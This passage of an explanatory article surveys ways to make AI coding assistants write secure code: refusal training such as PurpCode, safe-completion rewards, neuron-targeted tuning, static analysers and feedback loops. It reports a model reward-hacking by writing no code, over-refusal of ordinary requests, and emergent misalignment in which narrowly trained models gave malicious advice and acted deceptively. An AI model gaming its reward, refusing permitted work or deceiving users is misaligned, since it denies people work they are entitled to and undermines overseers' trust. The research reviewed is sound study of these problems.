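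A defender of written rules can reply that reducing the risk is worthwhile even if it never reaches zero. On the tasks behind the 4.6%, programs written without any security instruction failed 78.2% of the time. Over 50 tasks, that is about 39 unsafe programs instead of two or three, which leaves far fewer flaws for reviewers to find and attackers to exploit. Written rules also usually cost little. Dhuri's file added about three cents to Claude Code's average of 78 cents per application.

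This is a good reason to write the rule, especially for silent requests, where the user has no objection to secure code. It is a weaker reason when the user explicitly asks for the insecure method, and it doesn't justify leaving out other safeguards. Yan worries that a developer can write "never" in a rules file without realising that the rule still needs a separate control.

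## What does training a model to refuse achieve?

A written rule works only while it is in the model's context, where a user's request can compete with it. Refusal training changes the model's weights, so it affects every conversation, and a user can't undo it by deleting a line from a rules file. But training only makes some replies more likely than others, and the examples and scores that developers choose determine which ones.

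*PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method in enough detail to follow those choices. The team, from the University of Illinois, started with the 14-billion-weight and 32-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model. They won the defenders' side of Amazon's Nova AI Challenge, in which some university teams build safer coding models and others try to make those models fail.

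### Learning the rules

The method needs requests that tend to produce insecure code. The researchers collected about 92,000 code samples and kept the 7,288 in which a static analyser confirmed a weakness. Another language model turned these into 69,000 programming requests. Silent requests only describe what the program should do. Explicit insecure requests might require the program to run a system command with Python's `os.system` even though safer functions exist. The rest supply unfinished or flawed code and ask the model to extend it.

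In the first stage, *rule learning*, the model receives a long set of instructions with each of a sample of these requests. The instructions contain a general policy, a checklist for analysing the request, and notes on the weaknesses the request is likely to produce, with bad and good examples. The notes don't cover every weakness because the CWE catalogue the researchers used had 943 entries, too many to include. For a request to load a file in YAML, a common format for settings, the model's reasoning should cite CWE-20, improper input validation, and choose `yaml.safe_load` over `yaml.load`.

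The model writes eight answers to each request, and oracles check them. For code security, the oracle is CodeGuru, Amazon's static analyser. If any answers pass, one of them becomes a training example. The researchers then remove the long instructions and train the model on a short safety reminder, the request, and the answer with its reasoning.

Rule learning differs from a better prompt because it removes the notes. BRACE, the system used in Xu and colleagues' experiments to name likely weaknesses, has to look them up and add them to each request. After rule learning, the model should produce the relevant rule itself.

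### A reward for secure code

In the second stage, *reinforcement learning*, the model answers each request several times and the oracles score every answer. Training then makes answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.

At first, the researchers gave 1 to an answer that passed the security check and 0 to one that failed. But an answer without code contains no weakness, so it always passed, and the model learned to write no code. This is an example of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. The researchers changed the scores for security requests to these:

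| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Code in which the analyser finds no weakness | 1 |
| A refusal without code | 0.8 |
| Code in which the analyser finds a weakness | 0 |

A refusal still earns most of the reward because Liu and colleagues consider it better than vulnerable code and want the model to decline malicious requests. Whether training encourages a particular refusal depends on the model's other answers to the same request. If the model writes one secure program and two vulnerable ones, and refuses once, the average reward is 0.45. The refusal earns more than that, so training makes it more likely. If the other three answers are all secure, the average is 0.95, and training makes the refusal less likely because it earns less than the average.

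If the model's code passes with probability *q*, writing code scores *q* on average. Refusing scores higher whenever *q* is below 0.8, so a weak model trained on these scores alone would learn to refuse often. The researchers counteract this by mixing in 46,000 ordinary programming problems and 11,000 questions about basic security knowledge, on which a refusal scores zero.

The paper illustrates the format of the model's answers with a request for a Python script that sends an email and reports whether it was delivered. The request ends with "Ensure security measures are not considered." In its analysis, the model identifies that sentence as the critical one, and it declines to write code that intentionally leaves out security.

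That refusal would earn 0.8. A script that sent the email over an encrypted connection would earn 1 if CodeGuru found nothing else wrong. It would probably also suit the user better, since someone who adds such a sentence may only want a short script without much error handling. This illustrative example does not show how often the trained model refuses when it could have written secure code instead.

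Code that CodeGuru flags scores 0 even if it comes with a clear warning. The training therefore discourages the model from complying while warning the user, which is the response that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published documents seem to favour when a user insists on a risky method. PurpCode also bans insecure teaching examples, so the instructor gets only a description of the flaw in words.

### Results at each stage

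The researchers tested the 14-billion-weight model before training and after each stage. CodeLMSec is a public benchmark that uses the analyser CodeQL to judge whether code is secure. The red-team prompts come from 1,000 conversations in which contestants tried to make an earlier PurpCode model fail, and CodeGuru judged the resulting code. CWEval, which Xu and colleagues also used, runs the programs and checks that they both work and are secure.

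| Share of answers that passed | Before training | After rule learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLMSec | 39.6% | 54.7% | 98.4% |
| Red-team prompts | 47.9% | 59.1% | 79.3% |
| CWEval (Python) | 48.0% | 52.0% | 52.0% |

Reinforcement learning produced most of the improvement on the first two tests, but it depended on the earlier rule-learning stage. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers found it ineffective without that stage, because the original model did not produce good enough reasoning about security for the rewards to reinforce.

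Scores on CWEval barely changed. It has only 25 tasks in Python, so the rise from 48% to 52% is one extra task, and the larger model gained two. A test this small can miss a modest improvement, but one as large as the jump on CodeLMSec would have shown up.

The most likely reason for the difference is that an analyser doesn't flag refusals or code that does nothing, while CWEval gives credit for neither. The training may have had a similar problem, because the paper describes functional tests for the ordinary programming problems but none for the security requests. For those, the reward depended on whether the answer included code and whether CodeGuru flagged it. A program could then have earned the full reward by leaving out the risky feature.

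Some of the CWEval failures may also have had nothing to do with security. If a model cannot write a working solution to a task, teaching it to avoid security weaknesses won't help it pass. The trained model's general programming ability changed little during training. On two sets of ordinary programming problems with thorough tests, it solved 82.4% of HumanEval+, up from 79.9%, and 66.4% of MBPP+, down from 68.5%.

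The red-team result needs a different caution, because CodeGuru both supplied the reward during training and graded the test. Experiments by Lunghi and colleagues showed that a gain measured this way can mostly disappear under a separate oracle. Even by CodeGuru's standard, about a fifth of the trained model's answers failed. The people who wrote these prompts were trying to cause failures, so the failure rate for everyday requests should be lower.

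### When the security comes from not answering

SafeCoder, an earlier method, shows how misleading a high security score can be. *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (2024) introduced it as a way to train on pairs of programs, raising the probability of secure code and lowering that of unsafe code, while the model also learns from ordinary examples of following instructions. ProSec is a more recent method with a similar aim. Liu and colleagues applied both to the same 14-billion-weight model:

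| Test | Before training | SafeCoder | ProSec | PurpCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLMSec, secure | 39.6% | 97.9% | 52.1% | 98.4% |
| CWEval (Python), works and is secure | 48.0% | 20.0% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Benign CyberSecEval prompts, answered | 90.1% | 26.3% | 94.3% | 97.9% |
| XSCode, answered with secure code | 83.9% | 51.1% | 96.3% | 97.3% |
| HumanEval+, solved | 79.9% | 48.8% | 82.3% | 82.4% |

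SafeCoder and PurpCode score similarly well on CodeLMSec, but the SafeCoder model answered only about a quarter of 750 harmless CyberSecEval prompts that ask for code that might look like part of an attack. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model's security depends largely on over-refusal.

That is probably only part of the explanation. Their judge counted irrelevant or unsafe answers as failures, along with refusals, and the model's score on ordinary programming problems fell by 31 percentage points, so it may have become worse at answering in general. The SafeCoder paper also says that the method does not address models that have already had instruction training, as the model in this comparison had. The result is therefore more useful as a caution about interpreting CodeLMSec scores than as a fair test of SafeCoder.

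ProSec improved results on CodeLMSec much less than PurpCode did, but the model it trained solved one more CWEval task. ProSec training also reduced the share of requests for help with cyberattacks that the model responded to safely, from 99.1% to 82.5%. Training a model to write more secure code evidently does not preserve its refusals of attack requests unless the training also covers those requests.

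Liu and colleagues built XSCode to measure over-refusal in ordinary programming. It has 589 short requests for standard features, each containing words associated with a security weakness, such as "raw query". A secure solution should exist for every request. Six graduate students picked the requests from more than 3,000 candidates, and the final set excludes any that express a preference for or against security.

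This makes XSCode a good test of whether a model overreacts to alarming words in a silent request. It doesn't measure how a model treats someone with a good reason to want insecure code. These figures don't count an engineer who needs a vulnerable function to test a scanner as wrongly refused, because the refusal is correct under PurpCode's policy.

Over-refusal also depended on the stage of training. The 32-billion-weight model answered 84.4% of benign CyberSecEval prompts before rule learning, 62.5% after it, and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The final increase suggests that the mixture of rewards worked as intended.

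### A written rule with and without training

The researchers compared their larger model with five others released in 2025. They gave all six a system prompt that banned vulnerable code, even for educational purposes. Because every model had the same written rule, the comparison shows what PurpCode's training adds to it, although the models also differ in size, age and general ability.

| Model | CodeLMSec, secure | Red-team prompts, secure | Benign CyberSecEval prompts, answered | XSCode, answered with secure code |
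|---|---|---|---|---|
| PurpCode-32B | 94.8% | 77.6% | 92.7% | 93.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 78.1% | 50.1% | 77.5% | 87.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 77.1% | 48.1% | 89.2% | 86.9% |
| o4-mini | 67.6% | 53.6% | 92.5% | 85.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.1% | 57.3% | 96.1% | 84.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.8% | 44.2% | 94.0% | 87.6% |

PurpCode-32B gave answers that failed the security check in 22% of the red-team conversations, even though the contestants had designed those conversations to defeat a smaller PurpCode model. With the rule alone, the other five models gave failing answers in 43% to 56% of them. Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 answered slightly more of the benign CyberSecEval prompts than PurpCode-32B did.

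PurpCode may lead partly because it is strict about code that is harmless in context. One CyberSecEval prompt asks for a method that uses SHA-1 to turn text into a key with a fixed prefix. Sonnet 4 wrote it as requested, CodeGuru flagged the code for using a broken cryptographic algorithm, and Liu and colleagues present the warning as correct. The prompt doesn't say what the key is for. If it is a cache key, Sonnet 4 lost a point for following a reasonable instruction.

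The training also made the model's code more secure in other languages, even though the researchers optimised it for Python. On another part of CyberSecEval, the share of secure answers from the 32-billion-weight model rose from 74.6% to 94.3% in Python, from 48.5% to 83.0% in Java and from 56.4% to 66.1% in C. The model may have learned some general habits, such as checking input, as well as particular Python functions.

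All the models in the table are now old, so it says nothing about how PurpCode would compare with current ones.

### Training for a safe partial answer

PurpCode's reward is the same for a one-line refusal as for one that explains the risk and suggests another method. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI method that gives a higher reward to the refusal with an explanation and an alternative. OpenAI used this method to train GPT-5.

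The researchers object to traditional refusal training because it makes a model's decision to refuse depend on the intent it infers from the prompt. In their example, two prompts ask for the same technical details about igniting fireworks material, but the second sounds slightly more suspicious. The older model o3, which OpenAI had trained to refuse, answered the first in full and refused the second.

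Their alternative teaches a model to choose between a direct answer, a *safe completion* that gives only general guidance, and a refusal that offers a reason and alternatives. During reinforcement learning, one scoring model rates the answer's safety and its helpfulness from 0 to 1, and the two ratings are multiplied:

*reward = helpfulness × safety*

A fully unsafe answer gets no reward, however helpful it is, and a safe but useless one gets very little. A clear explanation or a workable alternative also counts as helpful. In an invented example, a bare refusal of the request "join the strings, keep it simple" might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A parameterised query with a one-line explanation might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.9.

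The researchers trained two versions of a model resembling o4-mini that differed only in their safety training, one with refusal training and the other with safe-completion training. Human reviewers compared their answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, some of them harmless. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's answer more helpful in 30%. The safe-completion model's unsafe answers also tended to have less severe potential harm, according to automated grading.

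The tests covered requests that could help someone do harm, including cyberattacks, and not weaknesses in ordinary code, so it is unclear whether the same method would produce safer login pages. The safety rating depends on a written policy for each category of request. The policy for wrongdoing is based on whether an answer would make a harmful act materially easier. A developer who asks for a joined query isn't asking for help with wrongdoing, so the insecure query could score 1 for both safety and helpfulness, and training would then encourage the model to write it. OpenAI would need a policy that counts insecure code as unsafe, and would have the same problem as someone writing a rules file, which is how to define insecure code.

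A safe partial answer still doesn't give the instructor the flawed code needed for the lesson, but if the model explains what it changed, the instructor is not confused by a silent substitution. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing line of research that replaces bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives, so this approach is not unique to OpenAI.

### Changing a small part of the model

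PurpCode and safe completions train a model through its answers to many kinds of request. *GoodVibe* instead tries to find the part of a model that matters most for security and change only that. It aims to make secure code more likely when users make quick requests that don't mention security.

The researchers show the model code samples labelled as secure or insecure and have it classify them. They then calculate how sensitive its error is to each *neuron*, a small unit within the model that has its own set of weights:

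*security score of a neuron = average of |∂L/∂θ|*

Here *L* is the classification error and *θ* the neuron's weights, so a high score means a small change to those weights would alter the error a lot. The researchers select the 50 highest-scoring neurons in each layer of the model, group those that behave alike, and train on examples of secure code while keeping the rest of the model fixed. This adjusts an average of 1.9 million numbers instead of about 9 billion.

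They tried it on six open-weight models, with prompts from the CyberNative collection and a small language model as the judge. They also tested a one-line instruction, "write code in a secure manner", with and without the training. These are the average shares of programs that the judge considered secure:

| Model and prompt | C++ | Java |
|---|---|---|
| Original models | 35.1% | 59.3% |
| Original models with the instruction | 51.6% | 75.0% |
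| GoodVibe models | 87.5% | 76.0% |
| GoodVibe models with the instruction | 82.9% | 80.6% |

Training achieved far more than the instruction in C++, but the two were almost equal in Java, where a team could have got most of the benefit by adding one line to the prompt. Combining them helped in Java but slightly lowered the C++ result, so the effects are not additive.

The measured improvement also depends on the judge. When GPT-5.2 graded the code, the share rose from 46.1% to 75.5% in C++ but only from 66.7% to 71.5% in Java. The C++ gain was clear under every judge the researchers tried. None of these judges tested whether the programs worked. Scores on general reasoning and coding benchmarks fell by about 1% on average, with larger drops in coding for some models.

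Choosing the right neurons did make a difference. Training the same number of random neurons gave results that were 24.0% lower in C++ and 14.9% lower in Java. (SafeCoder did better than GoodVibe in Java in this study and somewhat worse in C++, but its C++ results ranged from 36% to 99% depending on the model.)

GoodVibe does not target intentional requests for insecure code, but its training can affect them. The researchers' main example is a `strcpy` task like the one in the tests by Xu and colleagues. Asked for a string that "will cause a buffer overflow", meaning it will spill into neighbouring memory, the original model wrote a program without any size check, and the tuned model added one. The check makes the program better for most users, but someone preparing a demonstration of buffer overflows could not use it.

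### What a stated purpose changes in training

Experiments that do the opposite of refusal training, by training models to write insecure code, show that a model can learn more from its examples than the behaviour they contain. In their 2025 work on *emergent misalignment*, Betley and colleagues trained models to answer coding requests with insecure code that the user had not asked for. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), the models then behaved badly on unrelated subjects, for instance by giving malicious advice or acting deceptively. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

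Betley and colleagues trained two control groups of models, one on secure code and the other on insecure code requested for a benign educational purpose. Neither showed the same broad change, so insecure code alone did not cause it. What the models learned depended on whether the request gave an innocent reason for the flaw.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code but added a system prompt to each example that described the bad behaviour, such as one telling the model that its code often contains subtle errors. When tested without this prompt, the models misbehaved much less outside coding. A similar prompt that did not mention errors had no such benefit. The researchers suggest that a flaw is less surprising to a model when the context accounts for it, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour everywhere.

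The protection covered only behaviour outside coding. The models still wrote insecure code after the researchers removed the prompt, and some new system prompts, even "You write secure code", brought the wider misbehaviour back. Tan and colleagues found similar patterns in models trained on the educational examples, which suggests that a teaching purpose works in much the same way as the prompt.

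Developers who train models to refuse could therefore include examples that answer legitimate requests for deliberately vulnerable teaching code. Stating the teaching purpose in those examples might avoid the broad damage that the same code could otherwise do. The result also lends some support to Anthropic's concern that narrow training can affect a model's behaviour more widely. But these experiments trained models to write flawed code, so they don't show that PurpCode's strict ban on teaching examples has any comparable side effect.

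### What training leaves open

Training can reinforce only the differences that its oracle detects. CodeGuru has 131 documented detectors for Python, and PurpCode's collection of vulnerable code covers 90 CWE types, which is a wide range for such a dataset but a small part of the CWE catalogue. One of the most common types in the collection is failing to release a resource, such as a file that stays open after an error. This can slow or crash a program, but it is hardly what most users mean by insecure code. An administration page without a login check could earn the full reward if no detector flagged the missing check.

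A broader set of oracles would reduce this problem. Developers could also add tests that run the code and try to exploit it, but they would need working tests for tens of thousands of requests. Even then, training would only change how likely the model is to write insecure code. The paper that introduced SafeCoder acknowledges that the method makes secure code more likely but gives no formal guarantee about any particular program.

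More training does not let a model verify why someone wants a vulnerable query, either. PurpCode refuses everyone, whatever their reason. An exception for teaching would be as easy to abuse if it were trained into the model as if it were written in a rules file.

Finally, anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it. The University of Illinois team released PurpCode's models and training method publicly, which lets other researchers check and improve the work but also lets users alter the models. The emergent-misalignment experiments showed that further training on a narrow set of examples can weaken safety behaviour a developer has built in. Users can also retrain a model whose weights are private if the company sells fine-tuning as a service, as Tan and colleagues did with GPT-4.1 through OpenAI.

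Targeted methods could make such changes easier. GoodVibe acknowledges that someone could use its method to strengthen harmful behaviour instead of secure coding. This hardly matters for a beginner who types "join the strings" into a commercial assistant and doesn't want to retrain anything. It matters more for someone who wants a model that will write hidden flaws on request, although that person can also write a query that joins strings by hand.

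## What does static analysis catch and miss?

A trained model still writes some insecure programs, so a team has to check the code as well. A static analyser examines only the code, so the wording of the request cannot affect the result. If a user tells a model to "join the strings, keep it simple" and the model builds a query that way, a suitable rule flags the query just as it would if the model had joined the strings by mistake. Whether a suitable rule exists depends partly on how the tool examines the code.

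### Three ways to find a joined query

The simplest technique is text search. A *regular expression* describes a pattern of characters, such as the word SELECT followed later on the same line by a quotation mark and a plus sign. That pattern matches the first line of the joined login query. The search is fast and works even on fragments that would not run. But it also flags a comment that quotes the query as a bad example, and it misses the same query if the model uses one of Python's ways of inserting the name without a plus sign.

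A more advanced tool first turns the code into a *syntax tree*, a record of its structure that shows, for example, a call to `execute` whose argument is two strings joined together. A rule can then match any such call, regardless of spacing and line breaks. As Lunghi and colleagues explain, the analyser Bandit builds such a tree for Python programs, and Semgrep uses rules that follow the syntax of the source code. This rule would still miss the login example, which stores the joined string in a variable called `query` and passes that variable to `execute`. Some tools solve this by looking up what the variable contains.

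Neither technique checks where the joined text came from, so both rules flag even a harmless query joined from two pieces of fixed text. *Taint analysis* deals with this by following the data. Its rules list *sources*, where outside data enters the program, and *sinks*, where such data is dangerous. In the joined login query, the visitor's input passes from a form field (a source) into `name`, from `name` into `query`, and then into the first argument of `execute` (a sink), so the analyser raises an alarm. In the parameterised version, the input reaches only the second argument, which is not a sink.

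The techniques differ most when a helper function builds the query:

```python
def find_by(column, value):
    return "SELECT id FROM users WHERE " + column + " = '" + value + "'"

cursor.execute(find_by("name", name))
```

The table shows how each of the rules described above would respond to this code and to some variations.

| Code | Text search | Syntax-tree rule | Taint analysis across functions |
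|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor's name joined inside the call to `execute` | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| Comment that quotes the joined query | False alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| Two pieces of fixed text joined inside the call | False alarm | False alarm | No alarm |
| Helper called with a visitor's name | Alarm | Missed | Alarm |
| Helper called only with fixed text | False alarm | No alarm | No alarm |

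Text search flags the helper no matter what calls it. The syntax-tree rule finds only a function call inside `execute`, not a joined string. Taint analysis follows `name` into the helper, where it becomes `value`, and back out into the query. A version that needs less computation because it examines one function at a time must treat the helper's result as either dangerous or safe, and either choice will sometimes be wrong.

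CodeQL can follow data across functions because it first stores the whole program in a database and then runs its rules as queries on that database. This made it too slow for Lunghi and colleagues, who wanted to run an analyser after every line a model wrote.

Taint analysis also depends on its lists. If the login page uses a company's own web framework and nobody has listed its form fields as sources, the analyser treats `name` as harmless. Lunghi and colleagues cite research which found that fixed lists caused both false alarms and misses in FlowDroid, a mature taint analyser for Android apps.

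### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some mistakes would remain even with perfect lists. In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that if a question about what programs do has the answer yes for some programs and no for others, no procedure can answer it correctly for every program. One such question is whether a program can ever run a visitor's text as a database command.

No analyser can be right about every program. For example, a program could search the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two prime numbers, running the joined login query if it finds one and searching forever if it doesn't. The program is insecure only if such a number exists, a question mathematicians have been unable to settle since 1742. An analyser that was always right would settle it. Any other computation could replace the number search, so the analyser could also tell whether any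 computation ever ends. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can do that.

An analyser that always finishes must therefore miss some flaws, raise some false alarms, or leave some programs undecided. The theorem doesn't determine how often this happens. Ordinary code, such as a login page, rarely depends on unsolved mathematics, and most misses in practice have simpler causes, such as nobody having written a rule for the flaw.

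The theorem also allows useful guarantees, because it concerns what arbitrary programs do, while a checker can enforce a stricter condition on how people write them. Python's `LiteralString` type is for text that comes from the program itself. If a database library declares that `execute` accepts only this type, a type checker can reject every query that contains a visitor's input, even one built in a helper function. Programmers can still join fixed pieces of text, so code that sorts a list by one of a few permitted columns can pass.

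Such a checker rejects any program it cannot confirm is safe, including some harmless ones. The Rust compiler similarly rejects some harmless programs to prevent memory errors outside `unsafe` blocks. Each guarantee covers one kind of weakness and holds only if programmers avoid the language features that bypass the check.

### Meta's CodeShield

Most analysers aim to catch many common flaws quickly and offer no guarantee. Meta designed one of them, CodeShield, for AI-written code. It grew out of the Insecure Code Detector, which *Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023) introduced to test language models. The detector had 189 rules, based on text search and syntax patterns, covering 50 CWE types in eight programming languages.

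The researchers ran the detector on open-source code and collected the lines it flagged. They then either had a language model turn the surrounding code into a request or gave the model under test the ten preceding lines to continue. They ran the detector again on the code the models wrote. On average, it flagged code in 30% of cases across the seven models tested, all now long out of date.

To check the detector, they labelled 50 model answers in each language by hand and found that it had 96% precision and 79% recall. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) gives the same figures for CodeShield, which runs on the same detector. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025), a paper on Meta's wider set of safeguards for AI agents, also gives these figures, citing *CYBERSECEVAL 3*. The three papers therefore appear to report a single measurement from 2023.

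That measurement probably overstates the detector's accuracy. The test requests came from code it had flagged, so the models' mistakes were likely to be ones it had rules for. The detector is also designed to find risky coding practices, whether or not an attacker could exploit them in that program. An alarm about a harmless use of a risky function could therefore count as correct.

CodeShield scans code in two stages. The first takes about 60 milliseconds (Meta's documentation page for the tool gives a looser limit of 100). If it finds something suspicious, a slower second stage takes about 300 milliseconds more. In Meta's own use, the first stage was enough for about 90% of inputs. Because the second stage examines only what the first one flags, it cannot catch a weakness that the first one misses.

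Chennabasappa and colleagues illustrate CodeShield with a coding agent that has to filter users by email domain. The agent copies a query built by joining strings from a popular web post, and CodeShield rejects the change until the agent switches to a parameterised query. CodeShield's recall of 79% doesn't support the paper's conclusion that "unsafe code never lands", and the paper says elsewhere that CodeShield may miss weaknesses that depend on context. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* recommends running further static and dynamic checks before releasing the code.

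### The same tool on safer code

Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, depends on how much of the code is insecure. Suppose a model writes 1,000 snippets, 300 of them insecure, and CodeShield performs as reported. It catches 79% of the insecure snippets (237) and misses 63. If 96% of its alarms are correct, it raises about 247 alarms. About 10 of those are false, which means it wrongly flags 1.4% of the 700 secure snippets.

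Suppose a better model writes only 30 insecure snippets, and the tool's error rates stay the same. The tool catches about 24 of them but also flags 1.4% of the 970 secure snippets, or about 14.

| | 300 of 1,000 insecure | 30 of 1,000 insecure |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure snippets caught | 237 | about 24 |
| Insecure snippets missed | 63 | about 6 |
| False alarms | about 10 | about 14 |
| Precision | 96% | about 63% |
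| Share of unflagged snippets that are insecure | 8.4% | 0.7% |

With the better model, more than a third of the alarms are false, although the tool hasn't changed. Programmers may start to ignore the tool's alarms just as the code improves. But a snippet without an alarm is much more likely to be secure than before.

The error rates might also change. If better models and prompts mainly remove the obvious flaws that rules can describe, the analyser will find a smaller share of the flaws that remain.

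### Results against independent labels

Tests that use human review or exploits to determine which programs are insecure give much lower figures than CodeShield's. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared CodeQL and Semgrep with human labels on 1,080 Python programs. GPT-4o wrote the programs for 108 tasks, criticising and revising its own drafts. Each task targeted one type of weakness, and reviewers recorded whether the program contained it.

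The second reviewer labelled 108 of the programs independently and agreed with the first almost every time. The two experts who labelled programs for Lunghi and colleagues agreed much less, probably because they had to judge whether a whole program was secure rather than whether it had one named flaw.

Lunghi and colleagues ran Semgrep and Bandit on working programs written by three models and compared the alarms with the results of separate vulnerability checks: security tests in SecEvalPlus, exploits in BaxBench, and a language model judge in RiskyPy. The table gives their results for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the strongest of the three models.

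| Study | Code | Tool | Insecure programs | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firouzi and Ghafari | 108 Python tasks | CodeQL | 39% | 67% | 34% |
| Firouzi and Ghafari | 108 Python tasks | Semgrep | 39% | 52% | 54% |
| Firouzi and Ghafari | 108 Python tasks | Both tools agree | 39% | 76% | 30% |
| Lunghi and colleagues | SecEvalPlus | Semgrep and Bandit | 62% | 75% | 4% |
| Lunghi and colleagues | BaxBench | Semgrep | 41% | 39% | 32% |
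| Lunghi and colleagues | RiskyPy | Semgrep and Bandit | 46% | 48% | 94% |

A tool that flagged programs at random would have a precision equal to the share of insecure programs, so that column is the baseline. CodeQL clearly exceeds it on the Python tasks. On BaxBench, an alarm does not help predict whether an exploit will work. On RiskyPy, the analysers caught nearly every insecure program by flagging about 90% of all working programs, including many secure ones.

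The recall figures depend heavily on how researchers chose the tasks. The creators of RiskyPy kept only tasks on which Bandit or Semgrep had flagged a model's solution, so high recall is almost built in. Many weaknesses in SecEvalPlus leave no recognisable pattern in the code, and there the analysers missed at least 94% of the insecure programs by every model. (Few alarms came up on SecEvalPlus at all, so its precision figure is rough.)

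A tool can estimate the overall rate of insecure code accurately even when it misclassifies many individual programs. Semgrep classified 60% of GPT-4o's programs as secure, compared with the reviewers' 61%. But it missed roughly 200 insecure programs and wrongly flagged about as many secure ones, so the errors cancelled out. Its results were good enough for estimating the rate of insecure code, but not for deciding which programs to accept.

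Both tools passed a program with a plausible-looking check meant to keep redirects within a company's own website, but outsiders could bypass it. GPT-4o often proposed this code as secure, and found and fixed the problem only after the researchers named the type of risk.

Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026), in *Beyond Static Guarantees*, ran Bandit and Semgrep on 1,355 Python files from three security datasets, and neither tool flagged 654 of them. GPT-5.4-nano, a small language model, then found possible weaknesses in 235 of those files. A second agent built on the same model wrote attacks, ran them in an isolated environment, and confirmed or partly confirmed a weakness in 95 files, or 14.5% of the 654 that had passed both tools.

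The rate for everyday code is probably lower, since these datasets contain a lot of deliberately vulnerable code. The agent could also have inflated the rate by accepting weak evidence for flaws that the same model had proposed. But it attacked only the candidates the model picked out, so it would have missed any weakness the model overlooked.

Both analysers missed some of the weakness types that the agent confirmed most often, including CWE-916, storing passwords with a hash that is too fast. A tool can search for MD5 by name, but SHA-256 is a sound choice for many other purposes, so a rule must also detect that the value being hashed is a password. Researchers add other methods to cover gaps like this. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) used custom scripts for weaknesses that CodeQL's standard queries did not report, along with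 a manual review of every snippet.

### Missing checks and hidden purposes

An analyser's rules match code that is present, so they don't catch a missing check. Written rules that ban particular code have the same gap. Suppose a web page displays an invoice according to the number in the page's address. The page requires visitors to log in but doesn't check that the invoice belongs to them, so every customer can read every other customer's invoices. None of the page's function calls is dangerous. The same code would be correct for a page of product descriptions, and nothing in it marks which data is private.

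Lunghi and colleagues say that pattern-based rules cannot detect flaws such as missing authorisation checks, errors in business logic, and weaknesses that depend on how the program runs. A more powerful analyser would not find missing authorisation checks by itself, because someone first has to specify who may see what.

A team can set up its own project so that static analysis catches missing ownership checks. It could require every page to load invoices through one function that checks ownership, and then write a rule that flags any page that reads the invoice table directly. This takes work, and the rule is useless in any other project.

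Static analysers also don't take the purpose of the code into account. This makes a tool like CodeShield much harder to manipulate than a model, because a user who claims to be teaching a class gets the same result as anyone else. But it also means that the tool flags insecure examples written for a real class, and flags MD5 used for a cache key if its rule only matches the function's name.

Semgrep's most common alarm on BaxBench was a false positive every time. The rule behind it warns against letting an application accept connections from outside, which is risky on a developer's laptop. But BaxBench's web applications run inside *containers*, which are isolated environments, and have to accept outside connections so that the tests can reach them.

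The usual remedy is to record exceptions. The maintainers of a training application can exclude its lessons folder from analysis, and BaxBench's developers could switch off one rule. Colleagues can see and question these exceptions, unlike a purpose stated in a chat. Many analysers also accept exceptions written in the code itself, so a team has to make sure the model cannot add them.

### Returning the alarms to the model

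*Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop* (Blyth, Licorish and Treude, 2025) tested the same approach as Einstein and colleagues, returning an analyser's alarms to the model for correction. It used GPT-4o, with Bandit checking security and Pylint checking general code quality. Within ten rounds, the rate of security issues fell from over 40% to 13%.

Experiments by Lunghi and colleagues showed that the number of alarms can fall much more than the number of real weaknesses. They also showed how the corrections affected the programs.

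In *Steering*, one of the methods they designed, Semgrep runs after each line the model writes. If it raises an alarm, the software deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the alarm and a recommended fix to the prompt, and lets the model continue. They compared this with FDSP, an older method in which the model proposes several repairs of a finished program and refines them until Bandit finds nothing. They also tested Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and revises its own code with no analyser at all. These are the results for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on RiskyPy, the benchmark that suits analysers best:

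| Method | Works | Works and is secure | Text generated, relative to no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 96.3% | 52.5% | 1× |
| Steering | 82.2% | 64.4% | 1.7× |
| FDSP | 77.6% | 66.2% | 9.8× |
| Self-Refine | 89.5% | 63.5% | 18.3× |

All three methods increased the number of programs that were both secure and working, but also the number that were broken. Self-Refine did nearly as well as the others, which means much of the gain came from giving the model a second pass focused on security. The analyser mainly reduced the computation needed, because Steering rewrites only part of a program.

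The loops did not help two older models, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Qwen2.5-72B. These models did best on alarms that needed only a simple substitution, such as replacing one XML reader with a safer one. Removing Python's `eval` usually means rewriting the code around it. DeepSeek solved this in 21 of 33 cases and broke no programs, while Qwen2.5-72B solved it in 2 of 63 and broke 23. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving AI-written code, also reports that the model's ability matters. In one experiment, CodeQL's raw messages helped every model, but a stronger model's explanations of those messages mainly helped models that were good at following instructions.

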